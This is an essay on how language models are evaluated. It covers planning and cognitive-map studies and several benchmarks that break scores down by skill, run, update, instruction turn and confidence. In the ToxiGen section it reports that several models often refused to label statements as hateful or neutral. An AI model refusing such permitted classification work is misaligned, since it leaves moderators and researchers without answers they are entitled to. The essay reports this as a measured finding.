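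The inverse test gave mixed results, and Imani and Palangi acknowledge that a model biased towards answering zero would pass it without calculating anything. In the associativity test, they split each sum in two, asked for each part separately and then asked for the total of the two answers. This improved accuracy, especially for GPT-4, much as writing out the steps had in *Sparks*. They call the paper a work in progress. They suspect that tokenizers, which cut text into the pieces a model reads, contribute to the errors but are not the root cause.

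### Whether the prompt is to blame

A model that fails a made-up task may still have the ability being tested but need a different prompt. In CogEval's own results, a step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's score on ordinary shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00, so the first prompt alone would have badly underestimated what GPT-4 could do on that task. Newer models can be just as sensitive to the prompt. In the maze experiments of *SpatialBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of small mazes given as text but only 34% of mazes drawn as a grid, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from complete failure to 78% when it reasoned step by step.

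The best reply is that each experiment compares prompts written in much the same style. GPT-4 nearly always found a goal one step away but missed about half of those three steps away, so it had evidently understood the question. Imani and Palangi's zeros also did not make the task harder to understand. Better prompts did not always help. A step-by-step prompt did not make GPT-4 better at shortcuts that involved teleporting. In the preprint of the CogEval paper, Momennejad and colleagues also described two standard search methods to GPT-4 and suggested that it use them. Both helped it find short paths within a cluster, but only one helped with paths into the next cluster, and only slightly and at one temperature.

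They add that a very detailed prompt can supply the algorithm itself, in which case the test measures how well the model follows instructions. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out that some reasonable prompt would work. These experiments can show that a model is unreliable under ordinary prompts, and often where it goes wrong, but not that it lacks the ability. Momennejad and colleagues mostly respect this limit by denying only "out-of-the-box" planning, but their suggestion that the models have no cognitive maps goes beyond it.

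### Later models

That suggestion now looks too broad. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could work out relationships the text did not state, even when the names were random letters. The researchers then replaced a model's internal state at "Beth" with its state at "Eve" from a story about another family. The model answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so it had stored the family structure separately from the names.

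Qin and colleagues changed the models' internal state and observed the effect, so their study provides the causal evidence that *Attention Satisfies* lacked. But each description had only three entities and two stated relationships. The models stored relationships mainly as separate pairs and joined them when a question required it, without building one overall map. This fits CogEval's finding that models could list connections but often failed to chain them into a route.

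Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering, have improved at planning. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), two such models, each with 14 billion parameters, improved by 30% to 60% over the ordinary Phi-4 on route planning, logic puzzles and scheduling, although their training did not target these tasks.

At least some reasoning models have continued to invent connections. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) examines graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes added a connection that was not in the prompt and wrongly concluded that no colouring was possible. The model can also omit real connections. For *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), researchers read 20 traces in which DeepSeek-R1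 had wrongly reported that there was no path in a large graph. In 15 of them, it had left out a necessary connection that it had stated earlier. Its later steps were consistent with one another, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

These studies do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, so they cannot show whether the newest systems still make such mistakes. Software tools offer another remedy. *GraphWalk* (2026) found that models without tools often gave up on a search too early or started from the wrong point. Tools for moving through the graph made them much more successful, although some models then found the right evidence but gave the answer in the wrong format.

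## Benchmarks that report more than a single score

CogEval, the attention study and the arithmetic tests each looked closely at one ability in a few models. In *Eureka*, Balachandran, Chen, Palangi and six colleagues (2024) tried to look as closely at many abilities at once, running 12 models from six families on eight benchmarks of language and vision. They wanted an alternative to leaderboards, which rank models by a single score. They concluded that "there is no such best model". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B led more often than the others, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best at recognising objects and GPT-4o at locating them. An overall ranking depends on how much each skill counts, and the right weights depend on what the model is for.

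They also thought the usual benchmarks had become too easy. Several models already scored above 85% on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and new releases often gained only a point or two. They therefore picked benchmarks on which all or at least roughly half of the models scored below 80%, either overall or under some important condition. The 12 models and their scores are now long out of date, but the ways of analysing them are still relevant.

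### Splitting up the scores

The GeoMeter benchmark tests whether models can tell from an image which simple shapes lie on top of others, or how stacks of blocks rank by height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 48.7% overall, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro with 46.2%. But 986 of the 1,086 questions are about depth and only 100 about height, so the overall score mostly reflects depth. Gemini did better on height, with 32% to Claude's 29%, and the other five models scored between 13% and 19%. The paper's example height question has six possible answers. If that is typical, those five models did about as well as guessing on height, but their overall scores of 35% to 42% don't show this.

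FlenQA keeps each question the same while adding irrelevant text around the two short passages needed to answer it. As prompts grew from 250 to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), accuracy fell by 7 points for Llama 3.1 405B and by 31 for Mistral Large. At 3,000 tokens, GPT-4o got 96% of questions right when the passages came first and 77% when they were scattered through the text.

Balachandran and colleagues also reran KITAB, the book-list test, on nine models. These are four of them, on queries with one constraint besides the author:

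| Model | Listed books that met the constraint, from memory | The same, with full list supplied | Correct books found, from memory | Perfect answers, with full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 87% | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55% | 89% | 17% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 85% | 20% | 31% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 47% | 75% | 23% | 27% |

Every model still had the most trouble with rules about a title's last letter, although newer models had improved more on these than on most other rules. Sorting the queries by author revealed more, because most models performed about equally well on famous authors but differed on obscure ones.

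### The same question three times

In the second analysis, the authors gave each model the same prompts three times at temperature zero, the setting that should make answers most repeatable. One sample was 150 questions from MMMU, a set of college-level problems with pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro's result varied across the three runs on 26% of these questions, compared with 1.3% for GPT-4o.

The average score hides almost all of this variation between runs. On a sample from IFEval, which tests formatting instructions, 14% of Gemini's results changed between runs, yet the standard error of its overall score was only 0.44 points. If ten answers go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the score stays the same. A stable average is good enough for comparing models, but not for someone who has built a product on one of them and needs consistent answers. Palangi and his co-authors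 suggest rounding in the hardware and the internal design of some models as possible causes, but don't settle on one.

### Updates that break old answers

A new version of a model can score higher than the old one and still get wrong what the old one got right. Here is an invented case with 100 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 62 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 18 |

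A leaderboard would show only that the score rises from 70% to 74%. The new version repairs 12 answers (progress) but breaks 8 others (regression). A user whose work depended on those eight questions is worse off, and so is a company that had tuned its prompts to the old version.

Balachandran and colleagues counted such cases in the GPT, Claude and Llama families. After an update, the share of books that met the constraint fell noticeably, by at least about ten points, on 17% to 19% of KITAB queries. GPT-4o found noticeably fewer of the correct books than GPT-4 on 20% of queries and more on 12%. On MMMU, GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by only 0.4% because many newly correct answers were offset by newly wrong ones.

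Some of these regressions must be noise. GPT-4 Turbo's results changed between identical runs on 11% of the MMMU sample, so comparing the model with itself would also show regressions. The authors mention randomness as a possible cause but do not estimate its share. Randomness can hardly explain the regressions from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B, however. Neither model's results varied on the repeated KITAB queries, yet the update made results noticeably worse on 17% of queries.

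### When the name of a group counts as hate

ToxiGen, one of Eureka's eight benchmarks, is the dataset of machine-written statements that Palangi and Ray described in their blog post. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) shows how lopsided older datasets could be. In one of them, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are in toxic posts, so a filter that flagged every mention would be right about more than 93% of them without having learned to recognize hatred.

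ToxiGen contains 10,563 toxic and 10,367 neutral statements about Jewish people, and similar numbers for each of the other 12 groups. The same filter would now get only about half of the statements right. Splitting the result by label would show that the filter catches every toxic statement but misjudges every neutral one. A filter also couldn't rely on swearwords, because 98% of the statements contain no slurs or profanity. Hartvigsen and colleagues also trained existing filters on ToxiGen's machine-written statements, and the filters improved by 7% to 19% on three datasets written by people.

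Eureka asked language models to label 8,960 of these statements. Most of the models erred in the other direction, with lower accuracy on toxic statements than on neutral ones, and only Mistral Large showed the reverse. For the Claude models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, the gap was often more than 40 points. Much of the gap arose because these models often refused to label a statement, which counts as an error. Eureka concludes that they are unsuitable for moderating content. That seems right, but a model that refuses to label hate speech may still be able to recognise it. Eureka reports refusal rates separately, so a reader can distinguish refusals from wrong labels, which accuracy alone would not show.

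Splitting the results by group revealed a gap even for the most balanced model, GPT-4o, which was right on 86% of all statements but only 75% of those about Jewish people.

### Instructions, tables and forecasts

Palangi's later papers with colleagues at Google build the breakdown into the test itself. Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*, took 71 conversations about images, up to 20 turns long, and inserted as many as six instructions along the way, such as "Start every sentence with the letter S" or a limit of four sentences. Each instruction holds for the rest of the conversation, and a program checks whether the model obeys it. The main metric, Programmatic Instruction Following (PIF), is a fraction:

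PIF = instructions followed / instructions given so far

A reply that obeys three of four instructions scores 0.75. Under a stricter metric, PIF-N-K, the model generates N replies at the same turn, and the turn passes if at least K of them obey every instruction. If three of four replies do so, the turn passes PIF-4-3 but fails PIF-4-4.

Average PIF for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. On PIF-4-4, Gemini and GPT-4o succeeded at only 11% of turns. To find out why, Epstein and colleagues repeated all the instructions at the end of the prompt. PIF rose by more than 20 points for each model, and Claude went from 0.77 to 0.97. Repetition should have made little difference if the models simply could not obey the instructions, so much of the failure lay in retrieving them from earlier in the conversation. Gemini reached only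 0.74, so it also had trouble obeying instructions placed at the end of the prompt. Repetition may also help by emphasizing the instructions, and the experiment does not separate this effect from easier retrieval. PIF does not measure whether the reply answers the question.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, apply the same idea to data analysis. They start with a clean table and a question, such as the average taxi fare per mile. A program then introduces one kind of defect, such as a missing value or a ride that ends before it begins, and computes the right answer from a repaired copy. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could run code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables but only 41% when the tables contained logical contradictions, even though the prompt told it to look out for them. With outliers, it answered 83% correctly. The question and most of the table stay the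 same, so the drop must come from the defects. However, the benchmark accepts only one way of repairing each table, while a human analyst might defend several.

In 2026 the focus moved from answers to the reasoning and confidence behind them. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) grades the reasoning behind forecasts of, for example, electricity demand or share prices. A second model compares each explanation with a reference explanation and scores it from 1 to 5 on four points, including whether the numbers follow from the argument. When the researchers gave models the reference explanations, the share of forecasts that beat a simple repetition of the last cycle rose from about 40% to 57%. They take this as proof that the explanations are sound, but some of the benefit may be hindsight, because the system that wrote the explanations could look up events in the forecast period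 and revised them when the forecast missed the actual outcome. The results when models reasoned for themselves are more telling. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of solar power improved, while forecasts of Amazon's share price got worse, which the researchers attribute to invented stories about causes.

The other 2026 metric deals with the problem of the forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every day. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, and one estimator gives every answer 50% confidence. A second estimator gives each right answer 75% and each wrong answer 25%, which separates them completely, yet the standard measure of calibration ranks it lower. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose to score the decisions that follow from the estimates. The user trusts an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold u, which is higher when mistakes are more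 costly. The metric, EURO (expected utility renormalized by the oracle), compares the result with perfect decisions:

EURO = [(1 − u) × right answers trusted + u × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers]

When u is 0.5, the user of the first estimator rejects everything, and the formula gives 0.5 × 50 / 50 = 0.5. The second estimator gets 1. Across all thresholds, the first estimator averages 0.75 and a perfect one averages 1. This average is a single number, so Subramani and colleagues also report it by level of risk. On MMLU, the confidence of the six models they tested scored 0.90 when the penalty for a mistake was low and 0.54 when it was high.

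### The case for one number

A good argument for aggregate scores is that they can compare models tested on different benchmarks, which a table of separate scores cannot do. Once every model scores 95% on an old benchmark, researchers move to a new one, and the two sets of results are hard to connect. The research group Epoch AI solves this with its Capabilities Index, which it computes from 41 benchmarks. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. Suppose an old model was tested only on benchmark 1 and a new model only on benchmark 2. If a third model was tested on both, its results show how much harder benchmark 2 is, so the old and new models can be compared.

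The index also rests on the finding that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a single dimension of general capability that dominates the data. If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a long list of separate scores may mostly repeat the same information.

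However, a correlation of 0.73 means that one benchmark's ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in another's (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Epoch AI also warns that comparing models from very different years raises the correlations, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything. Eureka's 12 models all came out between late 2023 and mid-2024, and a general factor is less useful for choosing among models released so close together. Because an index starts from average scores, it cannot show whether a model's answers change from run to run or become wrong after an update.

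An index is better for following progress over the years, and a breakdown for choosing or repairing a model. Eureka still averages scores over related groups of questions, but not across different abilities, because earlier research had found that combined rankings over very diverse benchmarks are unstable.

### Tests that models fail

A harder objection is that Eureka's rule keeps only the tests that models fail, so the benchmark is bound to find failures. Its results therefore don't measure how often the 12 models went wrong in ordinary use, and a reader who judged the models' general performance by them would be too pessimistic.

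The authors can fairly reply that they state the rule openly, and that they wanted to compare models and find what needs work, which a test that every model passes can't help with. Comparisons between models, or between short and long prompts, can still be valid when the tests are all hard. They also point out that contamination casts less doubt on low scores than on high ones, since a model that does badly even on questions it saw in training has a real weakness, while one that does well may have memorized the answers. But they do list detailed image understanding and factual accuracy among the "fundamental capabilities" with which current models struggle, and readers could easily take that as a verdict on the models as a whole.

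### Easy questions, sixteen times

The same issue arises with a November 2026 benchmark that Palangi did not work on. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers kept a question only if a model from a small panel had got it wrong at least once. Sixteen of the 18 models they then tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target those models directly.

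The researchers ran each question six times per model and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. These are the top five models, with the two subject columns also requiring all 16:

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | Maths and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
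| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The five models score within about two points of each other on a single try, which makes the benchmark look saturated. When they have to be right on every try, they average 86% and their scores span 12 points.

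Part of this drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would manage that only about 60% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which is a steady weakness rather than inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues also have no human figure to compare with the 86%. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the top models did on a single try, but nobody asked them to answer 16 times.

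The breakdown by subject is more informative than either overall score. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55% to 98% on maths and algorithms, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.
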